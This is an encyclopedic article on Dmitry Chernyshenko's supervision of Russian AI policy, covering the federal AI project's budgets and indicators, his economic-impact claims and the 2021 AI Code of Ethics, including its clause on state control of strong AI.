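# Dmitry Chernyshenko and Russian AI policy, 2020 to 2024

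## His post and who else made Russian AI policy

Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister of Russia, was in charge of the government's work on artificial intelligence from January 2020 to May 2024 and has been again since 30 October 2026. He was born in 1968, studied computer-aided design and founded several companies in computer graphics, advertising and sports marketing. According to his biography from the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum, he then led the bid and the organising committee for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and from 2015 ran Gazprom-Media, one of the country's largest media groups.

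In his first term, Chernyshenko supervised a state spending programme for AI, backed a voluntary code of ethics that companies began to sign in October 2021, and spoke publicly about how far Russia should regulate the technology. Most of the record of this work comes from the Russian government and state media. His own part in it depends on what his post allowed him to do and on the other people and bodies that shaped the same policy.

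### Deputy prime minister and curator

President Vladimir Putin approved the cabinet of a new prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, on 21 January 2020. Chernyshenko joined it as an executive, as did other members. Aris (2020), in *Who's who in the new Russian government*, described the cabinet as a temporary, technocratic team whose one clear task was to carry out the national projects, Putin's large state programmes. Stanovaya (2020), in *Russia’s New Government Is Its Least Political Yet*, judged it the least political government Russia had ever had, with young, efficient ministers who kept out of politics.

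A Russian deputy prime minister usually has no ministry. Mishustin had nine deputies in 2020, one of them a first deputy, and in January of that year he approved an order dividing the subjects of government among them. PortNews, a shipping news agency, reported the order's standard formula in the case of First Deputy Prime Minister Andrei Belousov, who was to coordinate the work of federal executive bodies in certain fields and give them instructions. Interfax's *Borisov to oversee industry, fuel-and-energy sector, national defense* uses the same language of coordination for another deputy, Yury Borisov. Chernyshenko received AI as part of the digital economy, which Aris lists among his subjects along with innovations, the media, culture, tourism and sport.

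His other title was curator, which in Russian official papers means the deputy prime minister who supervises a programme, above the minister or official who runs it. *Цифровизация государства*, a presentation on the national programme Digital Economy, lists Chernyshenko as curator and Maksut Shadayev, the minister of digital development, as head. The programme ran from October 2018 to the end of 2024, so Chernyshenko took it over partway through. Both men are also named in the Russian government's *Паспорт государственной программы (комплексной программы) Российской Федерации Информационное общество*, the passport (the founding document) of a state programme called Information Society. It lists Shadayev as the "responsible executor", and the approval at the top of the page is from the government as a whole. The minister's staff do the work, while the curator makes sure they do it and deals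 with what they cannot settle among themselves.

"Curator" also has a looser use. In July 2021 Mishustin made his deputies curators of Russia's federal districts, as Interfax's *Deputy PMs become curators of federal districts* (2021) reported, and Chernyshenko got the Volga district. Governors still ran the regions there, so he oversaw work that others managed, as the curator of a programme does.

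### Who held which power over AI

Putin had fixed the direction of AI policy three months before Chernyshenko took office. His decree of 10 October 2019 approved the National AI Strategy, which runs to 2030. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a full translation. The strategy's general aims are a better standard of living, national security and a competitive economy, with Russia among the world's leaders in AI. It sets six tasks, covering research, software, data, hardware, skilled people and regulation. By 2024 Russia was to have far more AI specialists, more widely cited research, and microprocessors at least as fast and efficient as their foreign equivalents. By 2030 its software developers were to be among the leaders of the world market, and the shortage of specialists was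 to be over. Basic research was to work towards strong AI, the Russian documents' term for a system that can handle many kinds of task, though the strategy acknowledges that success could have harmful social consequences. According to the strategy, Russia needs ethical standards for AI, but excessive regulation could slow the technology down. The goals include almost no figures, and the government was to set the indicators and target values in an action plan.

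That omission gave the cabinet some discretion, but the rest of the strategy kept the president in overall control. Only he could amend the text, every three years, on proposals from the government, and the government had to report to him on progress each year. Between revisions he could direct ministers through instructions, which are lists of tasks he issues after meetings and speeches.

The presidential administration, the president's staff, had a second link to AI policy through Maxim Oreshkin. He was minister of economic development when Putin approved the strategy, and the management scheme at the time put him and German Gref, the head of Sberbank, in charge of a subcommission on AI. He moved to the president's staff in January 2020, the month Chernyshenko joined the cabinet. By 2026 Oreshkin was a deputy chief of staff with a formal role in AI policy equal to a deputy prime minister's.

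The strategy named one coordinator within the government, the Government Commission on Digital Development. Below it, the Ministry of Economic Development ran the federal AI project, the state spending programme planned for 2021 to 2024, and the digital ministry ran Digital Economy, the larger programme to which the project belonged. A curator was useful because disagreements between the two ministries had to go to someone above both. Yet Chernyshenko did not have the final say in the cabinet even on his own programme. IntelliNews reported in 2020 that Belousov, though he had just lost some of his powers, would still manage the national projects and work on making budget spending more effective.

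The government's Analytical Center, an expert body that serves the cabinet, had a supporting role that grew after Chernyshenko's first term. In June 2025 the government decided to use it as the base for an AI Development Center that would choose and spread standard AI systems, coordinate agencies, regions and businesses, and work on rules for AI security, according to Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025).

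Companies also had a large formal role. The strategy called for an association of businesses and research organisations to help the government write the action plan and to propose amendments to the strategy itself. The AI Alliance took on this role. Its members in 2021 were Sber (as Sberbank now calls itself), the internet companies Yandex and VK, the telephone operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor. A presidential decree thus gave firms that stood to gain or lose by Russian AI policy a right to be consulted on it. Sber had the most prominent part in the state's AI programme. It is majority state-owned and organises AI Journey, the yearly conference in Moscow at which officials and companies present their plans. Chernyshenko sat on Sber's supervisory board in 2020 and 2021 while also supervising the state's AI programme.

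### The handover of 2024 and the return of 2026

Chernyshenko gave up most of the portfolio when Mishustin formed a new cabinet in May 2024. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved him as deputy prime minister again on 13 May by 432 votes to none. Its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, listed his fields as science, higher education and schooling, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Chernyshenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024). On the same day the Duma approved Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister who also headed the government's staff. Grigorenko was already responsible for finance and supervision, and he now took on digital development and communications, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Grigorenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024).

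The official division of duties came a week later and was less of a clean break than the votes had suggested. Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024) summarises the government's statement. Chernyshenko would "continue to oversee" innovations, support for AI research and development, and the training of AI specialists, together with higher education and science. He was now responsible for the programmes for universities, schools and tourism, and he kept oversight of the digital ministry only in its work on the mass media. Chernyshenko therefore kept AI research and training, while Grigorenko took over the use of AI in the state and the economy. This is why Chernyshenko was still leading sessions on AI science in 2024 and 2025, when Grigorenko had the AI portfolio.

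Grigorenko took on more of AI policy. A new national project, Data Economy and Digital Transformation of Government, began in 2025 with a federal AI project as a central part, and he oversaw the new centre at the Analytical Center. On 26 February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies, co-chaired by Grigorenko and Oreshkin. Photographs in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show the finance, industry and digital ministers at the table for its second meeting, on 15 July, with Gref of Sberbank, the head of the online marketplace Wildberries and an adviser to the chief executive of Yandex.

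In October 2026 Putin released Grigorenko, who had supervised AI policy for the state, from the government. Grigorenko became a deputy chairman of the management board of Sberbank, the company with the most at stake in that policy. Mishustin divided Grigorenko's duties on 30 October. Irina Okladnikova, the new head of the government's staff, took the larger part, including supervision and inspection. The digital agenda would "return" to Chernyshenko, according to *Михаил Мишустин распределил обязанности между вице-премьерами* (2026), a report in the business daily Kommersant.

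Less than a month later he had Grigorenko's commission seats as well as his duties. Putin's decree of 26 November made him co-chair of the presidential commission, whose job includes coordinating the work of the authorities, the Bank of Russia and other organisations on developing and introducing AI, according to Коммерсантъ's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). He also became deputy chairman of the government's digital commission, chairman of its presidium and head of its subcommission on AI, as Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026) reported. The subcommission has a say in funding for the industry. In June 2026 Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation with the same name as the old national programme, was forming a working group within it on support measures for AI, according to Ведомости's *АНО «Цифровая экономика» запустит рабочую группу по господдержке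 ИИ* (2026). Under the new division of duties, Chernyshenko also coordinates Digital Economy.

| Date | His AI and digital subjects | Main programmes under him | His hold on the digital ministry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Digital economy and innovations | Digital Economy, which came to include the federal AI project | Its minister ran Digital Economy under him | Aris; *Цифровизация государства* |
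| May 2024 | AI research and development; training of AI specialists | Science and Universities; Education; Tourism and Hospitality | Mass media only | Interfax |
| October 2026 | AI policy; digital development; digital change in government | Data Economy; Youth and Children; Tourism and Hospitality | The ministry and its communications regulator | ПРАЙМ's *Вице-премьер Чернышенко будет отвечать за цифровое развитие* (2026) |

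The 2026 description of Chernyshenko's duties is more explicit about AI than the short summaries from 2020. According to the cabinet's press service, quoted by the state-owned business news agency ПРАЙМ, he is responsible for state policy on the introduction, development and use of AI technologies. The 2020 summaries mentioned only the digital economy and innovations. They may have omitted some duties, though, and the phrase "continue to oversee" in 2024 implies that AI research was already on his list before that May. AI policy has certainly become more prominent and now has its own clause in his job description. He has also gained influence over hardware, since his duties include building up long-term orders for Russian civilian electronics. The new tasks add to his existing ones, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Мишустин утвердил распределение обязанностей между вице-премьерами*, which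 suggests that AI research and application are again under one deputy prime minister.

### What he could decide and what he could only coordinate

A deputy prime minister can give orders in the policy areas he oversees. He can call ministers in, set them tasks and deadlines, and demand an explanation when they fall behind. In November 2026, Chernyshenko told every region that had carried out less than 70 per cent of its digital programme to send in a detailed plan within a week, according to a statement from his office carried in Агентство «Москва»'s *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*. A curator who used this power over officials steadily could do much to decide which parts of a programme moved forward and which stalled.

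His authority did not extend to the main choices. The strategy was Putin's, and under its terms the president must also decide on the revision that Chernyshenko announced in November 2026. The government had to approve programme passports. Money came through the federal budget, which the finance ministry drafts and parliament passes. Parliament would also have had to pass any binding law on AI. In Chernyshenko's first term, Belousov, who ranked above him, managed the national projects. In the second, Okladnikova has general control of them, prepares the government's draft decisions and organises its work on bills.

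Chernyshenko had even less authority outside the ministries. The Bank of Russia does not take orders from the cabinet, which partly explains why it now takes part in AI policy through a presidential commission that Chernyshenko co-chairs with a member of Putin's staff. The published lists of his duties do not put Sber, Yandex or any other AI developer under him either. He could offer them subsidies within an approved programme, invite them to meetings and ask them to sign documents.

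## The federal AI project he supervised

Chernyshenko supervised the federal AI project for most of its four years. The presidium of the Government Commission on Digital Development approved its passport, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), on 27 August 2020. The passport names Chernyshenko as curator and Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, as head. The project's stated goal was for Russian companies and citizens to use AI products built mainly on domestic technology.

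### How money was to reach firms, universities and research centres

The government gave most of the money for developers to intermediaries, one for each purpose, which then awarded the grants. A state fund for small technology companies supported small firms, open-source programmers and start-up projects in an accelerator, a short coaching programme for new ventures. The Skolkovo Foundation, which runs a technology park near Moscow, funded pilot projects. Its grants went to the customers, helping companies in priority industries try out AI systems that others had built. The yearly sums in the draft rules for these grants, which CSET translated, match those in the passport.

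The funding table in the passport divides the money as follows.

| Purpose | Federal money (billion rubles) | Other money (billion rubles) | Planned result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms, open-source developers, accelerator | 7.1 | 0 | 569 small firms with grants |
| Pilot projects through Skolkovo | 5.3 | 5.0 | 50 pilots |
| Research centres | 5.7 | 1.6 | At least 6 centres supported each year |
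| Schools, universities and courses | 2.2 | 0 | 10 bachelor's and 40 master's programmes |
| AI hardware | 6.9 | 0 | 3 specialised devices |
| Standards, security research, monitoring, hackathons, publicity | 2.2 | 0.3 | 111 standards, 115 hackathons |

Universities could win grants to design AI degrees, and the government's rules provided for at least ten. The non-profit University 20.35 was to give 6,119 people vouchers for professional courses in AI and related fields. Under the passport, 41,000 schoolteachers were also to retrain.

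The research centres were to work on subjects that included strong AI, trusted system software (software that users can rely on to be secure) and the ethics of AI. The government's Analytical Center distributed their grants. HSE University in Moscow was among the winners of the first competition. Another centre, at ITMO University in St Petersburg, was called "Strong AI in Industry". According to ITMO.NEWS, it was designing a system with Gazprom Neft to help engineers plan oil and gas facilities, and the centre's supervisor, Alexander Boukhanovsky, expected this to make planning a third more efficient. Such a tool is useful to industry, but much narrower than the general-purpose AI that the National AI Strategy meant by "strong".

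Six months after the selection, a working group that Chernyshenko chaired reviewed the centres' results and approved their further plans. The six centres became known as the "first wave". Their three-year cycle ended in 2024, according to HSE University's report on a later session at which he heard the results.

The passport also provided for an expert centre that would monitor the project, calculate its indicators, rate industries' readiness for AI and hold a yearly ethics forum. It was to report every year from 2021. A body with almost exactly these tasks, the National Center for AI Development, opened only in September 2022, under Sergei Nakvasin, a former deputy head of the Analytical Center. The procedure for its subsidy was still a draft at that point, according to Interfax's *National Center for AI Development opens in Russia*. The new center was a government body, and its tasks included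 measuring the progress of the government's own policy. Chernyshenko described it as a platform for choosing effective AI systems for business, science and the state.

### From 90 billion rubles to 36 billion

In early 2020 the project's planners wanted 125 billion rubles through 2024, including 89.7 billion from the state. By mid-August, before the project began, they had cut the total to 27.7 billion, including 22.4 billion from the state, according to Kommersant's *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* (2020). The newspaper had seen a letter from a deputy digital minister and the minutes of a 3 July meeting at which Belousov told the ministry to find about 25 billion rubles for AI within Digital Economy. This suggests that Belousov had more influence over the project's size than its curator, Chernyshenko, did.

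A source familiar with the budgeting told Kommersant that this was a change of method and that the 22.4 billion was only the "central part", for development work. The source said other ministries would pay for the rest from their own digitisation budgets, and the total might exceed the original sum. The passport partly supports this account. It lists 17 items on the use of AI in ministries and industries, all with dashes instead of funding amounts.

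The health ministry, the agriculture ministry and Rosselkhoznadzor, the agency that inspects farming, refused to approve the project because it gave them no money for their tasks, according to ICT.Moscow's *"Artificial Intelligence" federal project was approved* (2020). The project required the health service to have 20 AI products by 2024, each in use at more than 60 per cent of public medical organisations, and a quarter of fields or livestock farms to use precision tools or AI monitoring. The presidium approved the passport anyway, leaving the ministries to find money for these targets elsewhere.

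The project's passport lists total funding of 36.313 billion rubles, which matches the sum of its individual lines. ICT.Moscow gave the approved total as 36.6 billion, but this looks like a mistake, because the three parts it listed add up to 36.3 billion: 22.5 billion from the core programme, 6.91 billion from a state programme for the electronics industry and 6.9 billion from outside the budget. Federal money made up 29.41 billion of the total, about a third of the 89.7 billion first proposed. The hardware money from the electronics programme accounts for nearly all of the increase since mid-August.

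Nikolai Legkodimov of the consultancy KPMG warned in Kommersant that subsidies could hold AI back, because companies would become good at getting state money rather than at developing AI.

The project's actual spending is harder to establish, since officials' figures cover either parts of it or much larger programmes. Maxim Reshetnikov, the economy minister, said almost 300 AI start-ups had received more than 1.6 billion rubles between January and November 2022, according to AK&M's *For 11 months, 300 AI startups received state support* (2022). The passport had budgeted 1.9 billion for small-firm grants and related support that year, so spending on this part seems to have been roughly as planned. In October 2023 Mishustin added almost 1.2 billion rubles from the government's reserve fund. Правительство РФ's *Распоряжение от 5 октября 2023 г. № 2715-р* (2023) allocated 821 million of this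 to small-firm grants, 250 million to ten datasets and 107 million to six research centres.

Mishustin announced 5.2 billion rubles of federal AI funding for 2024, according to TASS's *Russian authorities budget around $54.05 mln for AI development in 2024*. The passport had planned 7.5 billion, or 5.9 billion without hardware, though the announced and planned figures may not cover the same items. The Digital Economy programme had spent 64.3 per cent of its federal money by 1 December 2024 and 99.7 per cent by the end of the year, according to ComNews' *"Цифровая экономика" в декабре 2024 г. добрала 35% недостающих расходов* (2025). AI was about a twentieth of that programme, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how much of its budget the AI project spent.

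An outside audit would help, but the state auditors assess whole ministries in their general budget review. In *Оперативный доклад об исполнении федерального бюджета* (2024), the Accounts Chamber found that the economic development ministry left 10.1 billion rubles unspent in 2023. That sum covers everything the ministry does, and nothing links it to AI.

### Sanctions and the hardware problem

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about a year into the project. That December the government approved a new AI roadmap to 2030. State funding fell from 56.8 billion rubles over five years in the 2019 roadmap to 24.6 billion up to 2030 in the new one, and expected money from other sources fell from 334 billion to 111 billion, according to Russian Life's *No Money, No AI* (2023). bne IntelliNews described the cut as more than tenfold. Both were summarising Kommersant, but the figures in Russian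 Life do not support a tenfold cut. State funding fell by a little over half in total, or to somewhat more than a quarter of its earlier level per year. The roadmaps overlapped with the federal project, so these sums cannot simply be added to its budget.

Sanctions also covered the foreign components on which Russian supercomputers and AI systems depended, as bne IntelliNews noted. The project had set aside 6.9 billion rubles for hardware, nearly a quarter of its federal money, but the 2020 plan called only for a market study, a shared centre where companies could design and test equipment, and at least three "niche" devices by 2024. Even complete success would not have replaced the imported processors on which large AI models run. The planners had taken access to foreign chips for granted. The science ministry's published 2024 results do not mention hardware.

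### Targets and results

The presidium approved the project's passport before anyone had approved a method for calculating any of its six headline indicators. The economic development ministry issued the first methods in an order of 2 July 2021, six months after the project began.

Some of the indicators are less impressive when broken down. The passport's target of 1,199 supported companies by the end of 2024 equals the sum of 569 small firms with grants, 50 Skolkovo pilots and 580 accelerator projects. Almost half of the "companies" would therefore be projects that had been through a coaching programme, and one firm could be counted more than once.

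The target for specialists trained has a similar make-up. Until 2024, the planned growth in "AI specialists" consisted of people who had taken a professional course. The target was to rise from 650 people in 2019 to 1,916 in 2021, and the increase exactly equals the number of course vouchers planned for 2021. The increases for 2022 and 2023 match the planned vouchers in the same way. In 2024 the target jumps to 4,241 and includes new master's graduates for the first time, 2,000 of them.

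In July 2022 Chernyshenko forecast that the yearly increase in specialists would reach about 10,000 by 2024, according to Interfax's *Number of domestic AI solutions implemented in Russia to double by 2024*. That is more than twice the passport's figure. The firmest published results are for research, which the science ministry (Минобрнауки России) reported for 2023 and 2024 in *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения* and *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*.

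| Indicator | Target | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in leading journals, 2023 | 60 | 77 or 137, depending on the database | Science ministry |
| Articles in leading journals, 2024 | 90 | 165 | Science ministry |
| Papers at top AI conferences, 2023 | 60 | 83 | Science ministry |
| Papers at top AI conferences, 2024 | 90 | 111 | Science ministry |
| Russia's h-index in AI, 2023 | 53 | 84 or 76, depending on the database | Science ministry |
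| Russia's h-index in AI, 2024 | 56 | 78 | Science ministry |
| Small firms with grants | 569 by the end of 2024 | Almost 300 start-ups in January–November 2022 | Economy minister |
| Specialists trained, 2024 | 4,241 | Forecast only: about 10,000 a year | Chernyshenko |

The h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. Russia's value of 78 means that 78 Russian papers on AI have at least 78 citations each. The target for 2024 was 56, which Russia had already exceeded by at least 20 points in 2023, so meeting it required no further progress. The planners had either badly underestimated Russia's position or calculated the index differently.

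The h-index also depends on which database the ministry used. In 2023 it found 84 in Web of Science and 76 in Scopus, the two main international databases of scientific papers. For 2024 it reported 78 without naming the database. An h-index for the same body of work should not fall, because papers keep their citations, so the 78 probably comes from Scopus and would be a rise of two points in a year.

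An h-index can rise without any new research, because researchers keep citing old papers. It also doesn't show whether Russia is catching up, since other countries' values rise too. The article count is a better measure of current work, but it nearly doubled in 2023 when the source database changed.

The conference papers are the best evidence of progress, because top AI conferences reject much of what researchers submit. The passport gives a baseline of 33 Russian papers in 2019, and by 2024 the number had more than tripled. It is unclear how much of this increase the project caused. It budgeted nothing for the national publication targets, because the science ministry and the Academy of Sciences were to meet them through other programmes. The six funded centres were to produce 36 of the 90 conference papers planned for 2024. These counts do not measure Russian companies' ability to build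 competitive models or obtain the chips to run them.

### What he meant by economic effect

The project aimed to get companies and citizens to use AI, but none of its six headline indicators measured how many companies used AI or what they gained from it. The public relied on Chernyshenko's own statements for that information, and he used different units of measurement from one speech to the next.

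On 25 July 2022 Chernyshenko's office told Interfax that large-scale use of AI would have an annual effect of 1 per cent of GDP. The same day, Mishustin put him in charge of several high-technology fields, including AI. At AI Journey that November, Chernyshenko said that AI would add "exactly 1 trillion rubles" to the economy within a couple of years. According to Interfax's *AI implementation in Russia's economy to bring 1-trln-ruble effect in coming years* (2022), he had also said that AI would raise GDP growth by 1 to 2 per cent a year and that companies using AI had contributed more than 22 trillion rubles to GDP in 2021.

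In March 2024 Chernyshenko said the economic effect of introducing AI had exceeded 1 trillion rubles, according to TASS's *Third of Russian companies use artificial intelligence*. He repeated the figure in May and forecast an effect of over 11 trillion rubles by 2030, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. He did not say in either report who had made the estimate or how.

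The 22 trillion figure is the easiest to set aside because it covers the whole contribution of every company that used AI, including what those companies would have produced without it.

The Accounts Chamber found that Russia's 2023 budget deficit of 3.24 trillion rubles was 1.9 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about 170 trillion. "More than 1 trillion" could therefore be as little as 0.6 per cent of GDP, which is lower than the July 2022 figure but of the same order of magnitude.

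The forecast of 11 trillion has two possible meanings, and the difference is large. Suppose first that AI makes the economy 1 per cent bigger than it would otherwise be, and that the gain stays at that level. Each year then brings an extra 1.7 trillion rubles, and the seven years from 2024 to 2030 bring about 12 trillion in all. Now suppose that AI adds one percentage point to growth every year. The gains compound, and after seven years GDP is 1.01⁷ − 1, or about 7.2 per cent, higher. That is also about 12 trillion, but in the year 2030 alone. (Both sums use 2023 prices and leave out all other growth.)

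Chernyshenko's talk of "1 per cent" and "11 trillion" fits either case. Russia would be 1.7 trillion rubles a year richer by 2030 in the first case, and about seven times that in the second. His remark about growth of 1 to 2 per cent a year suggests the second, which is a far bolder claim. Alexander Isakov, an economist at Sberbank, estimated that active use of AI could raise Russia's potential growth from 1.5 per cent to between 2 and 2.5 per cent, according to RT's *Внедрение ИИ способно ускорить рост экономики России до 2,5%* (2026). That is a gain of 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so the upper end of Isakov's estimate matches the lower end of Chernyshenko's.

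In November 2026 he moved to yet another measure, saying that AI could free working time worth 12 to 38 trillion rubles a year, ПРАЙМ reported. Freed time adds to output only if people use it productively, so this is a ceiling on the possible gain. Twelve days earlier, analysts at Data Insight and SberMarketing had forecast a direct yearly effect in companies of up to 2.6 trillion rubles, according to Коммерсантъ's *Годовой эффект от использования ИИ может вырасти до 2,6 трлн рублей* (2026). The low end of his range is more than four times that amount.

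### How many companies use AI

His adoption figures have the same weakness. In November 2022 he said that AI use was close to 20 per cent among medium-sized and large companies in certain industries, with transport the most active. In March 2024 he said that a third of Russian companies already used it. The apparent rapid growth over those 16 months is not a reliable measure of adoption, because the first figure leaves out small firms and whole sectors, while the second, taken literally, covers every company in Russia.

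The share of companies found to use AI depends heavily on which companies are surveyed. The consultancy Yakov and Partners looked only at the 300 largest and found that 54 per cent had introduced AI in at least one business function in 2024, according to www1.ru's *More than Half of Major Russian Companies Implemented AI in Business Processes* (2025). None had confirmed using it on a full scale. If barely half of the largest firms had introduced AI in even one function, it is hard to believe that a third of all companies, including small ones, had done so. Chernyshenko's figure more likely came from a sample of larger firms in selected industries. The project's own readiness index used such a sample, with a minimum of 150 companies in ten industries.

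According to RIA Novosti, Chernyshenko said in October 2026 that 93 per cent of young Russians used AI. A student using a chatbot on a phone would count towards that figure, even if the chatbot were foreign, whereas the project aimed for the use of mainly domestic technology.

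## The 2021 AI Code of Ethics

The AI Code of Ethics is a voluntary set of principles for civilian AI that Russian companies and universities first signed on 26 October 2021. Its backers wanted the public to trust AI more, which they expected to help the industry grow. Chernyshenko promoted the Code, spoke at its launch and forecast how many organisations would join. But the idea was Putin's, and companies that develop AI played a leading part in writing the Code.

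### From Putin's request to the signing

On 9 November 2019, two months before Chernyshenko joined the government, Putin suggested at AI Journey that professionals and companies think about moral rules for dealings between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. He returned to the subject at the next AI Journey, on 4 December 2020. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from an American research organisation, translates his remarks. Putin said that strong AI would mean self-learning machines and that this brought risks. He wanted the legal and moral standards people had developed over millennia to apply also to AI.

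The AI Alliance wrote the Code in 2021 with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. Experts from HSE University and elsewhere helped. The AI Alliance also says that the presidential administration supported the work, and that the Code was discussed at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, and at the Civic Chamber, a public advisory body. Kommersant (2021) reported in a supplement on the Code that until then only Sberbank, Yandex and the software company ABBYY had such rules of their own. Two of the three belonged to the alliance, so they already had their own rules when they helped write the national ones.

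None of these accounts describes Chernyshenko as helping to draft the code. His connection was political and administrative, as curator of the federal AI project, which provided for work on AI ethics. TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021) reports him saying that more than 500 experts had taken part and submitted over 300 proposals. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, a set of slides for possible signatories, lists more than 1,000 experts. The two counts may cover different stages of the discussion.

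The signing took place in Moscow at a forum called "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust", which the Analytical Center organised. Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of Putin's staff, attended. All six members of the AI Alliance signed, as did the state nuclear company Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the Skolkovo Foundation and several leading universities.

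### What Chernyshenko said at the launch

According to HSE University, Chernyshenko reminded the forum that Putin had told the AI community in December 2020 to write its own code, and said that the text fully met the request. He called AI a "civilizational project" whose risks society and the state had to minimise. He said citizens needed to feel confident that their rights were protected, and he wanted both regulation and ethical rules to protect them.

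ITMO University reported that Chernyshenko also cited a poll in which 48 per cent of Russians trusted AI, a level he considered quite high. According to Kommersant, 42 per cent in the same poll did not trust it. He argued that mistakes in AI were especially risky because one system can affect a huge number of users. He said discrimination by sex or race was happening in "some countries", which he did not name.

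Chernyshenko said the Code agreed with UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics a month before UNESCO's member states adopted them in November 2021, so he must have been referring to a draft. After the adoption, Andrey Neznamov, who handled AI regulation at Sberbank, told Kommersant that the Russian Code already contained all of UNESCO's main principles and had a wider range of ways to carry them out.

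The two documents share broad values, including human rights, non-discrimination and human responsibility for what AI does. The UNESCO text also rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. The Russian Code has no provision on either of these uses, which chiefly concern the state's treatment of its citizens.

### What signatories agree to

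The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (English text, 2021) covers only civilian systems, and only matters that Russian law and technical rules do not already regulate. It addresses "AI Actors", a term that includes developers, customers, data suppliers, operators and the officials who write the rules. The first part sets out six principles.

| Principle | Main provisions |
|---|---|
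| Human interests and rights come first | Respect people's free will; obey the law; avoid intentional discrimination; assess risks |
| Responsibility in creating and using AI | Match precautions to the risk; do no harm; protect data; tell people when they are dealing with AI if it affects their rights |
| Humans answer for the consequences | Supervise systems; do not hand moral choices to them |
| AI belongs where it benefits people | Use systems for their stated purpose; encourage safe AI in line with national priorities |
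| Developing AI matters more than competition | Compare systems fairly; share data and warnings about serious vulnerabilities |
| Openness about abilities and risks | Give users reliable information about benefits, harms and limits |

Some of the firmest provisions, such as those on obeying the law and protecting personal data, largely repeat companies' existing duties. Where the Code goes further, the wording is often weaker. Developers "are encouraged" to assess the risks of their systems and to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal expert at HSE University who worked on the document, said that it prescribed an independent assessment of risks. But the Code only encourages an outside assessment, for critical systems in special cases, provided that this does not harm the system's performance or expose trade secrets.

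The clause on discrimination has a similar gap. Under the Code, companies should check that their algorithms and data do not *intentionally* discriminate. Yet Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, told the forum that the cause of discrimination was often the training data rather than the developer's prejudice. For example, a model might use names or telephone numbers to infer people's nationality without its developer noticing. The Code only encourages companies to create and use tools that detect such unintended discrimination. It also exempts rules that treat groups of users differently, as long as the company has openly declared them.

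The second part of the Code explains how it works in practice. Organisations apply to join and, once they do, agree to follow the recommendations. Each should appoint an ethics officer, preferably at once or within two months, who is responsible for the Code and answers questions about it. A commission considers applications and keeps a public register of signatories, and the AI Alliance runs the commission's secretariat.

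Joining is voluntary, but under clause 2.1 of the second part, joining and following the Code "may be taken into account" when an organisation receives support. The clause does not specify the kinds of support or how much a signature should count. Joining committed firms to so little that even a small possible advantage was a reason to sign for those hoping for a state grant.

### Clause 2.9 and strong AI

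The most unusual provision is clause 2.9, headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems). In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, the improved version makes further improvements, and so on. The concern is that the system's abilities could grow faster than people can check or control them. The Code mentions recursive self-improvement only in this heading.

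The clause's first sentence encourages developers to cooperate in identifying ways of creating strong AI and in preventing the threats it may bring. The second reads: "The use of 'strong' AI technologies should be under the control of the state." The drafters may have linked strong AI with self-improvement because Putin had described it in December 2020 as a machine that would teach itself and constantly improve.

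It is unclear which systems the clause covers. The Code takes its definitions from other Russian documents, and the National AI Strategy contains no test for recognising strong AI. The strong AI research centre at ITMO University, one of the first signatories, defined strong AI as AI that matches the creative work of a professional such as a designer or engineer. By that low standard, a good tool for planning oil facilities might need state control. If strong AI means a system that can do almost any intellectual task, the clause applied to no system in Russia in 2021.

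"Control" is just as vague. The clause names no responsible agency and doesn't define the term, which could mean a licence, an inspection, a right to shut a system down or state ownership. It applies to the *use* of strong AI, so a company could apparently build and test such a system before any control began. A system that improves itself might already be dangerous by then. Giving an agency power over companies would also take a law, because the code is voluntary.

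The Code does not cover military systems, although a defence official was among those most worried at the forum. Alexander Osadchuk, then acting head of the defence ministry's research directorate, warned against missing the moment when strong AI appeared and called for guaranteed control over its development. The civilian experts disagreed about when strong AI would arrive. Anna Serebryanikova, president of the Big Data Association, expected it in seven to ten years, depending on the industry. Kirill Kaem of Skolkovo expected it to take at least 15 years, and Igor Pivovarov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology expected it to take several decades.

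The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, a new English version from 2023, uses "general" instead of "strong" and puts "the issues concerning the use" of such AI under state control. The latter wording is closer to the Russian text, which refers to "the question of" using strong AI, though it looks softer than the 2021 English. The new version also corrects the sentence on cooperation. In the Russian text, developers are to identify and check *information about* ways of creating strong AI, which is closer to monitoring the field than the 2021 English suggests. Neither English version gives further detail on how control would work.

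Other changes in the 2023 version do depart from the Russian text. It refers to "national legislation" instead of the laws of the Russian Federation, drops two references to national priorities, and aims for an international school of AI development instead of a national one. These changes made the text easier for foreign organisations to sign. In 2023, 15 foreign companies joined at a Russia–Africa forum.

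### The forecast of 100 signatories

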